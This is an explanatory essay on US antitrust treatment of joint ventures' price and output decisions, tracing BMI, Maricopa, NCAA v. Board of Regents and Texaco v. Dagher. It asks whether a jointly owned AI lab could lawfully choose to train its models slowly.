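# Output decisions inside a legitimate joint venture: from BMI to Texaco v. Dagher, and whether a jointly owned AI lab could choose to train slowly

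## How antitrust law treats agreements between rivals and the firms they own together

United States antitrust law forbids competing firms from agreeing on prices or output, and courts usually condemn such agreements without hearing the firms' reasons. Four rival developers who agree to train their AI models more slowly therefore risk automatic condemnation, however good their motive. If they instead pooled their money, chips and staff in one jointly owned lab and left its board to decide what to train and when, could the lab lawfully choose the slow pace that its owners could not safely agree on as rivals?

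On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, relying on executives' public statements about slowing down. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint alleges a "horizontal" agreement, meaning one among direct competitors, to slow the rate at which the four companies improve their products. A jointly owned AI lab, by contrast, is still hypothetical, so the law on it has to come from older cases about joint businesses in gasoline, football broadcasts and other trades.

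A frontier lab is a developer that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. A training run is the long computation, on many specialised chips at once, that produces a model from data.

### Section 1 and the need for an agreement

The plaintiffs in that suit rely on Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which Congress passed in 1890. It prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade between American states or with other countries. Read literally, this would outlaw much ordinary business. For example, a mill that contracts to sell all its flour to one baker keeps that flour from every other baker. The Supreme Court long ago read the statute to prohibit only unreasonable restraints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, gives the example of two people who form a partnership, which restrains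 trade in a sense but is lawful if the restraint is not unreasonable. Much of the argument since the Court adopted this reading has been about how closely a court must examine a restraint before it may call it unreasonable.

Section 1 also requires an agreement between separate parties. A bakery that decides by itself to bake less has made no such agreement. Similarly, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a lab which pauses on its own, even under public pressure, raises little concern under Section 1. Section 2 of the Act covers monopolization, a different offence that a single firm can commit.

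A lab that pauses alone achieves little, because the other labs carry on. Felstead observes that the same features that would make a joint pause hold, such as firm commitments and checks that every lab has stopped, would also prove an agreement in court. A jointly owned firm is hard to classify as one company acting alone or several acting together, because its board makes one decision for one business, but its directors may answer to companies that would otherwise compete.

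### Three levels of review

If the owners of two rival bakeries agree to charge $5 for a loaf, a court will apply the per se rule, under which the plaintiff only has to prove the agreement to show that they broke the law. The bakers can't defend themselves by showing that $5 was a fair price or that one of them would have gone bankrupt at $4. The FTC lists price fixing, market division and bid rigging among the offences for which the law allows no defence or justification. Courts try to keep this category small. In *NCAA v. Alston*, the Supreme Court (2021) said that it condemns a type of restraint this way only after "considerable experience" with it, when it can confidently predict that nearly every instance would fail a full inquiry.

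That full inquiry is the rule of reason, and it is the default. *Alston* itself is an example. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sports, capped what colleges could give their athletes, and the athletes sued. The case went through the usual steps:

1. The plaintiff must show that the restraint substantially harms competition. The athletes showed that the caps held their compensation below what competing colleges would have offered.
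2. The defendant may then offer a reason why the restraint helps competition. The NCAA argued that unpaid athletes make college sport a distinct product which fans value.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive rule would reasonably achieve the same benefit. The athletes succeeded here on education-related benefits such as graduate scholarships and tutoring, and failed on pay unrelated to education.

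The trial judge needed ten days of evidence and came out with a split result, which the Supreme Court left standing.

The quick look falls between the per se rule and the rule of reason. The court skips the detailed study of the market but still lets the defendants try to justify their agreement. The standard illustration comes from the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, whom the Supreme Court quoted in a footnote to *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.*, a 1984 case about televised football. In his example, Ford and General Motors sell all their cars across the country through a single agent. Joint selling is not always unlawful, so the per se rule does not quite fit. But any judge would know without a trial that the two companies are large, that they could distribute their cars separately, and that the arrangement would end important price competition between them.

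The choice among the levels of scrutiny often decides the case. In *Alston* the Supreme Court cited a group of professors' count of 897 rule-of-reason cases decided since 1977. Courts disposed of 809 of them, or 90 percent, because the plaintiff had failed to show a substantial harm to competition. The figure probably overstates the plaintiff's disadvantage a little, since the count excludes the plainest cartels, which fall under the per se rule. Even so, a defendant is much better off under the rule of reason than under the per se rule.

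Under the rule of reason, a court would hear a slow-training lab's arguments about competition, but it may well decline to weigh whether slower AI is good for the world. In *Board of Regents* the Supreme Court repeated that the inquiry concerns the restraint's effect on competition, and added that good motives will not save an otherwise anticompetitive practice. The hardest precedent for AI developers is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the transaction, but does not count on it.

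### Why cutting output counts as raising the price

An output restriction is an agreement to make, sell or develop less than the parties otherwise would. Courts group such agreements with price fixing, even though they can look more innocent because nobody has mentioned a price. Simple arithmetic shows why courts treat the two alike.

Suppose that the two bakeries are the only ones in town, that each loaf costs $2 to make, and that the townspeople buy 1,000 loaves a day at $4 but only 850 at $5. At $4, the bakeries together make a profit of $2,000 a day. If they agree to charge $5, they sell 850 loaves and make $2,550. If they agree instead to bake only 850 loaves and say nothing about price, customers bid the price up to $5, and the bakeries again make $2,550. Either way, customers pay a dollar more per loaf, and the bakeries don't bake 150 loaves that people would have bought at $4. A ban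 on price fixing that left quantities alone would therefore be easy to evade. The Seventh Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court, noted in passing in a case about sulfuric acid that sellers can raise the price directly or by restricting output, with the same effect.

The Supreme Court wrote in *Board of Regents* that courts ordinarily condemn both price fixing and output limitation as illegal per se. The NCAA had capped the number of football games that colleges could televise, and the trial judge found that the networks paid such large fees because the supply of games was limited.

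Cutting output is profitable only if nobody else can fill the gap. Had one baker cut back alone, the other would have baked the missing loaves and taken the customers. For the same reason, a court can sometimes approve a joint venture's restraint after only a brief look. *Alston* describes an earlier case about a moving-van venture with between 5.1 and 6 percent of its market. Had the venture reduced its output, firms in the rest of the market would have taken over the business. But a small share is no defense for a plain cartel. The Court held in *Board of Regents* that when rivals have nakedly agreed to restrict price or output, a plaintiff need not prove market power, the ability to raise prices above the competitive level.

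It is less clear how well this reasoning applies to AI. A lab that delays a training run still sells its existing models, perhaps in larger quantities than before, but its customers lose the better model they would otherwise have had by now. The plaintiffs in the September complaint similarly argue that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value consumers get from paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026). Felstead defines output restrictions to include limits on development as well as production, so a coordinated pause seems to qualify. But the bread example relies on fewer units being sold at a higher price, which is somewhat different from slower improvement.

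### A shared bakery and its owners

Suppose the two bakers want a modern industrial oven that neither can afford alone. They each put up half the money to build a third bakery with one, and they split its profits and losses. Both also keep their own shops. The third bakery is a joint venture, a business that two or more independent firms own and run together. The two original firms are its parents.

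The American Bar Association's *Joint Ventures* warns that "joint venture" has no single precise meaning in antitrust law and may cover almost any pooling of resources by separate firms, usually short of a full merger. The FTC accepts that competitors sometimes need to collaborate, for instance to fund expensive innovation or lower production costs, and that these collaborations often help competition. It sees danger when the collaborators stop acting independently or gain the ability to exercise market power together.

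Calling an arrangement a joint venture therefore doesn't determine how antitrust law treats it. If the "third bakery" had no oven and did nothing except send both parents a price list every Monday, it would be a cartel. A legitimate venture pools capital, assets or risk. Its owners "share the risks of loss as well as the opportunities for profit", as the Supreme Court put it in *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006), quoting an earlier case.

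The shared bakery involves three decisions, which are easy to confuse because the same two people may make them all in one meeting.

One is the decision to form the venture. If the parents would otherwise have competed for the new bakery's customers, the town may lose some competition when the bakery opens. It may also gain cheaper bread, or bread that neither parent could have made alone. As the Supreme Court noted in *Dagher*, anyone who challenges a joint venture's creation must show under the rule of reason that creating it was anticompetitive. Forming the venture may also fall under Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which prohibits mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition.

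The shared bakery's owners must also settle how much it bakes and what it charges. The parents' representatives on the board are the obvious people to decide, but they are then literally two competitors agreeing on a price and a quantity. Still, a bakery that could not set its own price could hardly do business, and in *Dagher* the Court declined to apply the per se rule to a lawful venture's pricing of its own products. Because that case concerned price, it is harder to say whether a decision to bake less, or nothing, gets the same treatment. A jointly owned AI lab that chose to train slowly would depend on the answer.

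Suppose the two owners of the shared bakery agree, at one of its board meetings, that their old shops will stop selling rye bread. The old shops are separate businesses that still compete, and the agreement restrains that competition. Courts ask whether such a restraint is naked or ancillary. An ancillary restraint serves a legitimate collaboration and is judged together with it, while a naked restraint serves no such collaboration. The distinction comes from the common law, and *The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine after Dagher* (Werden 2007) traces its arrival in Sherman Act law to Judge William Howard Taft's 1898 opinion in the *Addyston Pipe* case.

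If each baker has taught the shared bakery's staff some valuable recipes, a promise not to use the other's recipes in a competing bread factory for two years is probably ancillary, because without it both bakers might have refused to share them. An agreement on the price of wedding cakes, which the shared bakery does not make, is naked. An agreement on rye bread could be either ancillary or naked. The bakers may need to commit their rye customers to the new oven to make it profitable, or they may just want higher rye prices.

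An AI slowdown could come about in any of these ways. Several developers might replace their own research programmes with one joint lab. They might keep those programmes and have the joint lab's board schedule fewer training runs. Or they might promise one another, as a condition of membership, not to train large models anywhere else, which would be the rye bread agreement on a larger scale.

### Who can sue

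Four kinds of plaintiff can bring an antitrust case over such a venture. The Justice Department can bring civil suits, and it alone can seek criminal penalties, which run up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors typically reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations such as price fixing. The FTC can challenge conduct that violates the Sherman Act under its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition, though it does not technically enforce the Sherman Act itself. State attorneys general may sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or for the state itself as a customer, and most states also have their own antitrust statutes. Private businesses and individuals can sue too, and according to the FTC they bring most antitrust suits.

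Private plaintiffs have a strong incentive to sue. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone injured in their business or property by an antitrust violation recovers treble damages (three times their losses), plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. If the two bakers overcharged by $1 on 850 loaves a day for a year, their customers lost $310,250, and the bakers would owe $930,750 before legal fees. Private plaintiffs can also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. The consumers suing the four AI companies want both treble damages and an injunction.

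In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors, according to a later update of *Joint Ventures*, leaving firms with less official help in judging beforehand whether an agreement is lawful. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) urged them to write it for courts, private enforcers and the public as well as for businesses and their lawyers. Even guidance favorable to safety agreements would give a lab only limited protection. As Felstead notes, a federal decision not to prosecute does not bind state attorneys general, and the lab could still face class actions for treble damages.

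## When joint price or output setting escapes automatic condemnation: BMI, Maricopa and Board of Regents

Defendants usually win once a court agrees to weigh their reasons, so the owners of a joint venture want above all to avoid the per se rule. Between 1979 and 1984 the Supreme Court decided three cases in which competitors (songwriters, doctors and colleges) had plainly set a price or a quantity together. The Court applied the per se rule only to the doctors, but the colleges still lost after it weighed their reasons.

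### One fee for millions of songs

Since 1897 American copyright law has given the owner of a song the exclusive right to perform it publicly for profit, but no songwriter can monitor every dance hall and radio station. In 1914 the composer Victor Herbert and several colleagues founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) to sell performance rights and catch people who played music without paying. By the 1970s ASCAP had 22,000 members and three million compositions. Broadcasters had set up a rival, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), which had another million compositions. Together they could license almost every copyrighted American song.

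ASCAP and BMI sold mainly blanket licenses. A station that bought one could play anything in the catalogue, as often as it liked, for a fixed term. It usually paid a percentage of its revenue or a flat sum, regardless of what it played. ASCAP divided its fees among its members by a formula based on how much, and in what way, broadcasters used their music.

The television network CBS had bought blanket licenses from both organizations since the late 1940s. In December 1969 its president asked to pay for each use of a song instead, and CBS sued the same month. CBS argued that the blanket license was price fixing because thousands of copyright owners who could have competed to sell their songs were selling them through a common agent at a common price. The trial judge dismissed the case after eight weeks of evidence, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the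 blanket license was price fixing and illegal per se.

In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (*BMI*, 1979), the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Byron White accepted that the songwriters had "literally" fixed a price. But two partners who set their firm's prices also literally fix a price, and they do not violate the Sherman Act per se. A court therefore has to examine the conduct before labeling it price fixing. White asked whether the practice, on its face, would always or almost always restrict competition and reduce output, or whether it was designed to make the market more efficient.

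The blanket license escaped automatic condemnation because it saved the cost of licensing music song by song. The trial judge had found that CBS would need between 4,000 and 8,000 separate transactions a year to do that, and for a nightclub or a small radio station the cost was prohibitive. Copyright owners would also have had to check what each buyer played, which few of them could afford. A single license to the whole catalogue removed most of this work, but it could not be sold without a single price, so the saving required an agreement on price.

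White also argued that the blanket license was "to some extent, a different product" from the songs in it. No songwriter could offer immediate access to millions of compositions, with protection against infringement suits by their owners. On this view, ASCAP was a seller in its own right, with the songs as its raw material, and not merely a sales agent for competing songwriters. Defendants in both later cases relied on this "new product" argument.

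The federal government's lawyers, McCree, Shenefield and colleagues (1978), supported ASCAP and BMI in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* but saw a limit to the argument. They wrote that it would be a different question if ASCAP's members had agreed on the prices of their individual licenses, or agreed to sell only through the blanket license. Neither agreement would be necessary to market the blanket license. In fact, any member could still license a song directly to CBS at any price, because a 1950 consent decree, a court-approved settlement with the Justice Department, let ASCAP take only nonexclusive rights. The trial judge found nothing that would have stopped CBS from buying licenses directly, and the Supreme Court relied on his finding.

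The license was also unlikely to reduce the supply of music, which helped it escape automatic condemnation. The Court observed in a footnote that any number of stations can use the same song at once, and that writers of popular songs received more of ASCAP's money and so still had an incentive to write. This makes *BMI* an awkward precedent for a venture that plans to produce less. The case is also somewhat unusual because the Justice Department had supervised ASCAP for decades and Congress had used blanket licenses in its own copyright legislation. White treated both facts as reasons for caution before condemning the practice outright.

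The decision settled only that the per se rule did not apply. Justice John Paul Stevens, the sole dissenter, agreed on that point but would have held the practice unlawful under the rule of reason. He objected less to the blanket license than to ASCAP's refusal to sell anything smaller. In 1971, for example, ASCAP refused NBC a license to 2,217 named compositions. Under a blanket license, a network paid no more for a current hit in prime time than for an unknown tune in the background of a soap opera, so it had no reason to look for cheaper songs, and new songwriters could not break in by undercutting established ones. ASCAP already calculated its members' royalties by use, and Stevens saw no reason it could not charge its customers the same way. He accepted that CBS could eventually have bought songs directly, but it would have had to set up a system for doing so while paying millions for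 another year's blanket license, and smaller buyers were even less able to buy directly.

After the case went back to the Second Circuit, Judge Newman (1980) held in *Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc. v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* that CBS had not proved any restraint, so the court did not have to balance harms against benefits. Newman reasoned that if a buyer can get individual songs from competing sellers and takes the package anyway, the buyer's own preference explains why the songs don't compete on price. He thought direct buying was realistic. One agency already brokered thousands of sales of the right to record songs on film soundtracks, and the trial judge had concluded that songwriters would be eager to deal with CBS. CBS also risked little by trying, because the consent decree entitled it to return to the blanket license if direct buying failed.

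CBS wanted ASCAP to charge a set amount for each use of a song. Newman found this ironic, because an association of competing songwriters that priced individual songs would be engaged in "classic price-fixing", at least where buyers could get those songs directly. A joint price for the whole catalogue was defensible because no member could sell the whole catalogue. That justification would not apply to a joint price for single songs, because individual members owned those.

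### Doctors who shared a price list

A group of Arizona doctors tried a similar defense before the Supreme Court in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982). About 1,750 doctors, roughly 70 percent of those practicing in Maricopa County, belonged to a nonprofit foundation that the local medical society had organized. The members voted on a schedule of maximum fees. The foundation calculated each maximum by multiplying the service's numerical weight by a dollar figure for the specialty. For general medicine that figure was $8 in 1972 and $10 in 1974, so the maximum fee for a service with a weight of 5 would have risen from $40 to $50.

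Insurers whose plans the foundation approved agreed to pay its member doctors up to the maximum, and the members agreed to accept that as full payment. A patient on such a plan could see any doctor, but had to pay the difference if a nonmember charged more than the schedule allowed. Members could charge less than the maximum, and could charge patients outside the approved plans whatever they liked.

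In Maricopa, the Supreme Court voted four to three to condemn per se a schedule of maximum fees that doctors had set for themselves, even though capping your own prices looks like the opposite of what a cartel does. The case reached the Court before any trial, so the justices had to assume that the doctors were right about the disputed facts, including that the schedule had saved patients and insurers millions of dollars. Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, thought a maximum price could disguise a uniform one, and the parties seem to have agreed that 85 to 95 percent of the county's doctors billed at or above the maximum. A shared schedule also tends to pay skilled and mediocre doctors alike, and it may discourage newcomers and new methods. Stevens refused to make an exception for professionals or for an industry that judges knew little about.

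The doctors' main argument was that their schedule made a new kind of insurance possible. Patients got a choice of doctors, a guarantee of full coverage, and lower premiums. The Court accepted that an insurer can promise full coverage only if somebody fixes the maximum fees in advance, but the doctors did not have to be the ones who fixed them. Blue Shield plans had drawn up their own fee schedules, and a state agency set the fees for a foster children's medical program that the Maricopa foundation itself ran.

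Stevens found the doctors' case "fundamentally different" from *BMI* because joining the foundation did not allow them to sell anything new. Each still sold his or her own medical services. They didn't sell insurance, profit from the policies, or have any financial interest in the foundation. Stevens contrasted them with partners who would otherwise compete but have pooled their capital and agreed to share losses as well as profits. The law regards such a partnership as "a single firm competing with other sellers in the market". If the doctors had run a clinic that offered complete medical care for a flat fee, an agreement among them on that fee would have been "perfectly proper". In *Dagher*, the Court took its description of a legitimate venture from this passage.

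Stevens did not explain at length why capital and risk should matter so much, but an example shows why. Suppose ten doctors open a clinic and sell a year of complete care to 2,000 patients at $500 each, taking in $1 million. If the care costs them $1.1 million, they lose $100,000 between them. If a clinic across the street charges $450, they may all lose patients. They therefore have a common interest in keeping costs down and offering a good service, and the $500 is a single firm's price for its own product. A member of the Maricopa foundation shared mainly a price list with some 1,750 colleagues, and he lost nothing directly if an approved insurance plan did badly.

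The foundations also did legitimate joint work. They reviewed whether their members' treatments were medically necessary and processed insurance claims, and Arizona did not object to either activity. But the Court noted that the foundations had never claimed to need the fee schedule for that work. Legitimate joint work thus doesn't protect a price agreement that isn't necessary for it.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the three dissenters, did not think *Maricopa* was so different from *BMI*. ASCAP sold only permission to use songs, which the owners could also have sold one by one. Its advantage was that nobody had to bargain over each song, and the foundations likewise spared insurers from bargaining with each doctor. Seven insurance companies had chosen to use the schedules, and doctors and insurers remained free to do business outside them. He thought a trial was needed to decide whether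 the agreement produced substantial savings that the parties could not have obtained without it.

Powell had a point about new products, since "medical care at a price known in advance" is as plausible a product as "all the songs at once". But almost any joint price list can be called a new product if it is described generously enough. The majority's test of pooled capital and shared risk is harder to satisfy with a clever description, because a court can check who invested what and who bears the losses. If only capital and risk counted, though, ASCAP might have failed too. Its members had pooled licensing rights and shared the receipts, and the *BMI* opinion hardly discusses what capital they had at stake. The better reading is probably that pooled capital and shared risk are enough to take a venture's own price out of the per se rule, and that a group without them needs a product that really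 depends on the joint price.

Health lawyers had to take the majority's version seriously. Fourteen years after the decision, an FTC speaker still called *Maricopa* the "Alpha and Omega" of how the enforcement agencies analyzed physician networks.

### A product that needs some agreement between rivals

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is the only one of the three cases in which the competitors had openly limited output. The NCAA had controlled televised college football since 1951. That year the University of Pennsylvania announced that it would televise all its home games anyway. The NCAA declared it a member in bad standing, the four schools scheduled to visit refused to play there, and Pennsylvania gave in.

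Under the plan for 1982 to 1985, ABC and CBS could each show 14 football broadcasts a season. Each promised the colleges at least $131.75 million over the four years. No college could appear more than six times in two years, and none could sell television rights outside the plan. Some of the colleges with the strongest teams negotiated a separate contract with NBC, which would have given them more appearances and more money. The NCAA threatened any college that went ahead with sanctions that would affect its other sports as well as football. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued the NCAA.

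The trial judge called the NCAA a "classic cartel", with production quotas and penalties for members who exceeded them. The appeals court held that the plan was price fixing and illegal per se. The Supreme Court agreed that the colleges had fixed prices and limited output, but it declined to apply the per se rule because in this industry some restraints between competitors were "essential if the product is to be available at all". A football team needs an opponent, and the two have to agree on the size of the field and the number of players. The Court thought college football also depended on agreements not to pay the players and to make them attend class, because a college that adopted such rules alone might soon be unable to compete on the field.

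The limits on television were not among these essential rules, since colleges could play football without them. But because the NCAA had to make some joint rules, the Court thought it fair to hear its reasons for this one. A group whose product depends on cooperation can therefore get a hearing for a restraint that turns out to be unnecessary. In deciding to hear those reasons, the Court gave no weight to the NCAA's nonprofit status or its respected role in amateur sport. A public-spirited charter probably wouldn't keep a lab out of the per se rule either.

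The NCAA did badly at the hearing. The trial judge had found that stations would show many more games, especially local ones, if the colleges were free to sell them. An economist from Ball State University cited its games against Indiana State, which people in both towns would have liked to watch. Prices had little to do with what viewers wanted. On one weekend in 1981, ABC carried Oklahoma against Southern California, both top-five teams, on more than 200 stations, and The Citadel against Appalachian State on only four. All four teams received the same fee.

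The NCAA argued that it could not raise prices, because advertisers who disliked them could buy time during other programs. The plaintiffs didn't have to prove market power to challenge a naked restraint, but the Court also thought the NCAA was wrong on the facts. Advertisers paid a premium per viewer to reach the audience for college football, and no other program attracted a similar audience. Since the NCAA controlled all the broadcasts, it had power over a separate market.

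The NCAA then had to justify the plan, and it first relied on *BMI*, arguing that the colleges were a joint venture that helped to market broadcast rights. But the networks chose individual games and made agreements with individual colleges, as they would have done without the plan, so the NCAA was not selling a package that no college could have sold alone. The plan fixed prices and reduced the number of games sold. ASCAP, by contrast, had put no limit on how much music anyone could sell and had left its members free to sell on their own. The Court cited scholarship that treats each member's freedom to increase output as central to judging a joint venture.

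The Court also used output to test the NCAA's claim that its television plan made football cheaper or easier to sell. If the claim were true, the Court reasoned, more games would have been televised at lower prices, but the trial judge had found fewer games at higher prices. Any venture whose purpose is to hold production down would struggle to pass this test, because the restriction itself would count as evidence that the venture isn't efficient.

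A second justification was that people would stop going to stadiums if they could watch every game at home. Studies from the 1950s gave this some support, but the trial judge found no evidence that it was still true. The plan was also a strange way to protect attendance, since it allowed football on television during all the hours when colleges were playing. The Court's more basic objection was that the NCAA had restricted televised games because it feared live games would not sell well enough against them. A monopolist raises its revenue in the same way, by restricting output, and the rule of reason does not allow the defense that competition is itself the problem.

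The NCAA's last, and better, argument was that spreading television money among colleges kept their teams evenly matched. The Court accepted this aim as legitimate, but the plan did not limit how much a college spent on football, and college basketball had stayed balanced without a similar plan. Balanced teams are desirable because close games are more attractive to watch. If people would watch considerably more football without the limits on televised games, those limits could hardly be serving that purpose.

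Justice White, who had written *BMI*, dissented with Justice William Rehnquist. He thought the majority had measured the wrong thing, because the trial judge had counted games but made no finding about total viewers, and one national broadcast may well reach more people than several local ones. White also considered an exclusive broadcast a new product. A network would pay more for a game that aired without competition from other games because it could deliver a larger audience to advertisers, so the higher fees did not prove that anyone was overcharged. He also argued that courts should give weight to the educational aims of nonprofit colleges, and that *Professional Engineers*, the case about competitive bidding and public safety, concerned ordinary commercial businesses.

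White's point that the choice of unit can decide whether output has fallen seems to me the strongest part of the dissent, though it did not persuade the majority. Later broadcast figures do not settle the question. The National Football Foundation's *Far Reaching Impact of 1984 Supreme Court Case on College Football* (2017) reports that the number of televised games rose from 89 in the year before the decision to nearly 200 in the year after. But White gave 89 as the number of network games alone in 1983, and counted 242 when he included games that stations had shown under various exceptions, so the foundation's two figures may not count the same kinds of games.

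### What makes a venture real

Rivals can therefore escape the per se rule in two ways. They can combine their businesses enough that they actually share an enterprise, like the doctors in the imagined clinic. Or they can offer something that could not exist without an agreement between them, as ASCAP did with its catalogue and the NCAA with its games. The Maricopa doctors had done neither, and it made no difference that they had set up a corporation with a board of trustees or sincerely believed they were saving patients money.

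To decide whether a venture is bona fide, a court will look for capital or other assets that the parents have put in and could lose. It will ask what the venture sells that the parents could not sell separately, whether it could sell the same thing without jointly setting the price, and what the parents may still do on their own. In *BMI*, their freedom to sell individually was one of the main reasons the license survived. In *Board of Regents*, the colleges had lost that freedom, which counted heavily against the plan.

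If several AI developers kept their separate labs and set up a council to vote on the largest permissible training run, they would look a lot like the Maricopa doctors. The council might also do valuable safety testing, but it could presumably do that without limiting training runs, just as the foundation could review treatments without setting fees. The developers would be in a much better position if they moved their chips, staff and money into one lab and shared its losses, because they would then resemble the clinic.

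Even so, the clinic's fee would only have escaped automatic condemnation. In *Board of Regents*, the Court wrote that joint ventures have no immunity from the antitrust laws, and the NCAA lost under the rule of reason. None of the three cases involved a fully integrated firm that had decided to sell less of its own product. ASCAP did not limit the use of its catalogue, and the NCAA limited what the colleges sold separately. Stevens said that the doctors in his hypothetical clinic could agree on what to charge, but he did not need to decide whether they could agree to treat fewer patients.

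## Texaco v. Dagher step by step

In 1998 Texaco and Shell combined competing gasoline businesses in one firm and shared its profits and losses, like the doctors in the clinic Justice Stevens had imagined in *Maricopa*. His remarks about the clinic weren't necessary to decide that case, so later courts could have disregarded them. When service station owners sued over the new firm's prices, the Supreme Court had to decide whether Stevens was right. In *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006), it held that he was, in a unanimous opinion of about six pages.

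### What the two companies put into Equilon

Texaco and Shell had competed fiercely at every stage of the oil business. In 1996, when both expected the industry to consolidate, Shell approached Texaco about combining their refining and marketing in the United States. In 1998 they formed Equilon Enterprises to run that business in the West and, with Saudi Refining, a sister venture called Motiva for the East. According to the Ninth Circuit's decision on appeal, *Dagher v. Saudi Refining Inc* (2004), the ventures' assets included twelve refineries, 22,000 branded service stations and more than 24,000 miles of pipeline. Together the ventures had 15 percent of the country's gasoline sales, and Equilon's share on the West Coast exceeded 25 percent. The companies projected savings of up to $800 million a year nationwide.

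Shell owned 56 percent of Equilon and Texaco 44 percent, and they split profits and losses in that ratio, regardless of which brand earned them. Texaco therefore gained nothing directly when a driver switched from Shell to Texaco. It still had some reason to care about its brand, because each parent kept its own trademarks and might one day sell under them again. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, noted in a May 2005 brief that Equilon had an initial term of 20 years but that either parent could leave after five, on two years' notice. The venture lasted only until 2002. Texaco was combining with Chevron, and Shell bought out Texaco's interest under conditions that the FTC had set.

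The parents also promised not to compete with the ventures in refining and selling gasoline. They remained rivals outside that business, where both still produced crude oil, operated abroad, and sold chemicals and fuel for aircraft and ships.

The FTC investigated the deal and alleged that its original terms would harm competition in seven markets. Texaco and Shell settled by consent decree, agreeing to sell some assets. The attorneys general of California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington also approved the venture by consent decree. The Supreme Court later noted that none of the decrees restricted what Equilon could charge for gasoline.

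Equilon kept selling Shell and Texaco as separate brands of gasoline. Each had its own additives, trademark and marketing, and the companies aimed Shell at affluent city drivers and Texaco at rural and blue-collar ones. Before the ventures, each company had set its own prices. Now a single Equilon employee set one price for both brands in each area, though that price could differ between, for example, Los Angeles and Portland. While crude oil fell from $12 to $10 a barrel, Equilon raised its prices by 40 cents a gallon in Los Angeles and 30 cents in Seattle and Portland.

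### An all-or-nothing claim

Those increases might have been useful evidence, but the courts never decided what caused them. Fouad Dagher and other station owners sued on behalf of about 23,000 Shell and Texaco dealers. They argued that charging one price for two brands was price fixing, illegal either per se or after a quick look, and they expressly gave up any claim under the rule of reason.

This strategy left the dealers with little to prove under the per se rule, because the companies more or less admitted that the two brands had the same price by design. The dealers would not have had to show that Equilon could raise prices while competing with several large oil companies. But they would lose if a court decided that neither shortcut applied, however much the single price had cost them.

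They did not challenge the formation of Equilon either, though the FTC's approval would not have barred such a challenge. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners*, filed in September 2005, the Solicitor General pointed out that California had successfully challenged a supermarket merger after the FTC had reviewed it.

The district judge, George King, at first let the case proceed. He reasoned that if a venture "could function perfectly well without price fixing", the price fixing was an extra restraint that did not deserve a full inquiry. After the parties had gathered evidence, he asked instead whether Equilon and Motiva were "mere window-dressings" for a conspiracy or were otherwise plainly anticompetitive. He decided they were neither, because the parents had negotiated at length and at great expense and had really integrated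 their operations. He added that every joint venture has to set a price for what it sells, so the dealers' theory would amount to a per se rule against ventures between companies with competing products. He granted the companies summary judgment, so they won without a trial.

King had shifted his analysis from the price agreement to the venture as a whole. The higher courts disagreed about which of the two to analyze.

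### The Ninth Circuit looks for a reason behind the single price

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed by two votes to one. Judge Stephen Reinhardt accepted that Equilon might be a legitimate venture but did not think that settled the case. If Coca-Cola and Pepsi formed a genuine venture to research new flavors and then set a minimum price for all soda sold nationwide, he wrote, the research would not excuse the price floor. A court therefore has to decide whether a restraint is ancillary or naked, which Reinhardt took to depend here on whether one price for both brands was "reasonably necessary to further the legitimate aims of the joint venture".

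The companies had little evidence that they met that test. One oil executive had said that the projected savings had "nothing to do with pricing". Reinhardt thought that separate pricing would probably have led to different prices at least some of the time, since the two brands appealed to different drivers. The companies replied that a single price protected them from suits under the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 statute that limits when a seller can charge different buyers different prices for the same product. Reinhardt answered that Shell and Texaco gasoline were different products, as the companies themselves had ensured.

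They argued more broadly that a joint venture must be free to price its own goods. Reinhardt objected that any group of companies could then create a venture as a front for price fixing. This worry seems overstated because, as Werden points out in answer to a similar one, a sham venture serving as a front for collusion is already illegal per se.

Reinhardt had a better argument from precedent. In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the only two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, had set up a joint company to print and distribute both papers and sell their advertising. Each kept its own newsroom. They set subscription and advertising rates together, pooled their profits in a fixed ratio and agreed not to compete with each other locally. The Supreme Court held the price fixing illegal per se, even though the joint company saved money. Equilon also had joint prices, a fixed split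 of profits and a promise not to compete. Congress soon passed an exemption for newspapers, which Reinhardt took as a sign that oil companies, too, should ask Congress for one.

He did not hold that joint ventures may never set prices. He wrote that his analysis would have been different if Texaco and Shell had merged their gasolines into one brand or developed a new product together. He might also have reached a different result if the venture had studied each brand separately and happened to arrive at the same price. These exceptions make the rule look somewhat odd, because Equilon could have improved its legal position by abolishing one of the brands, which would have given its customers less choice.

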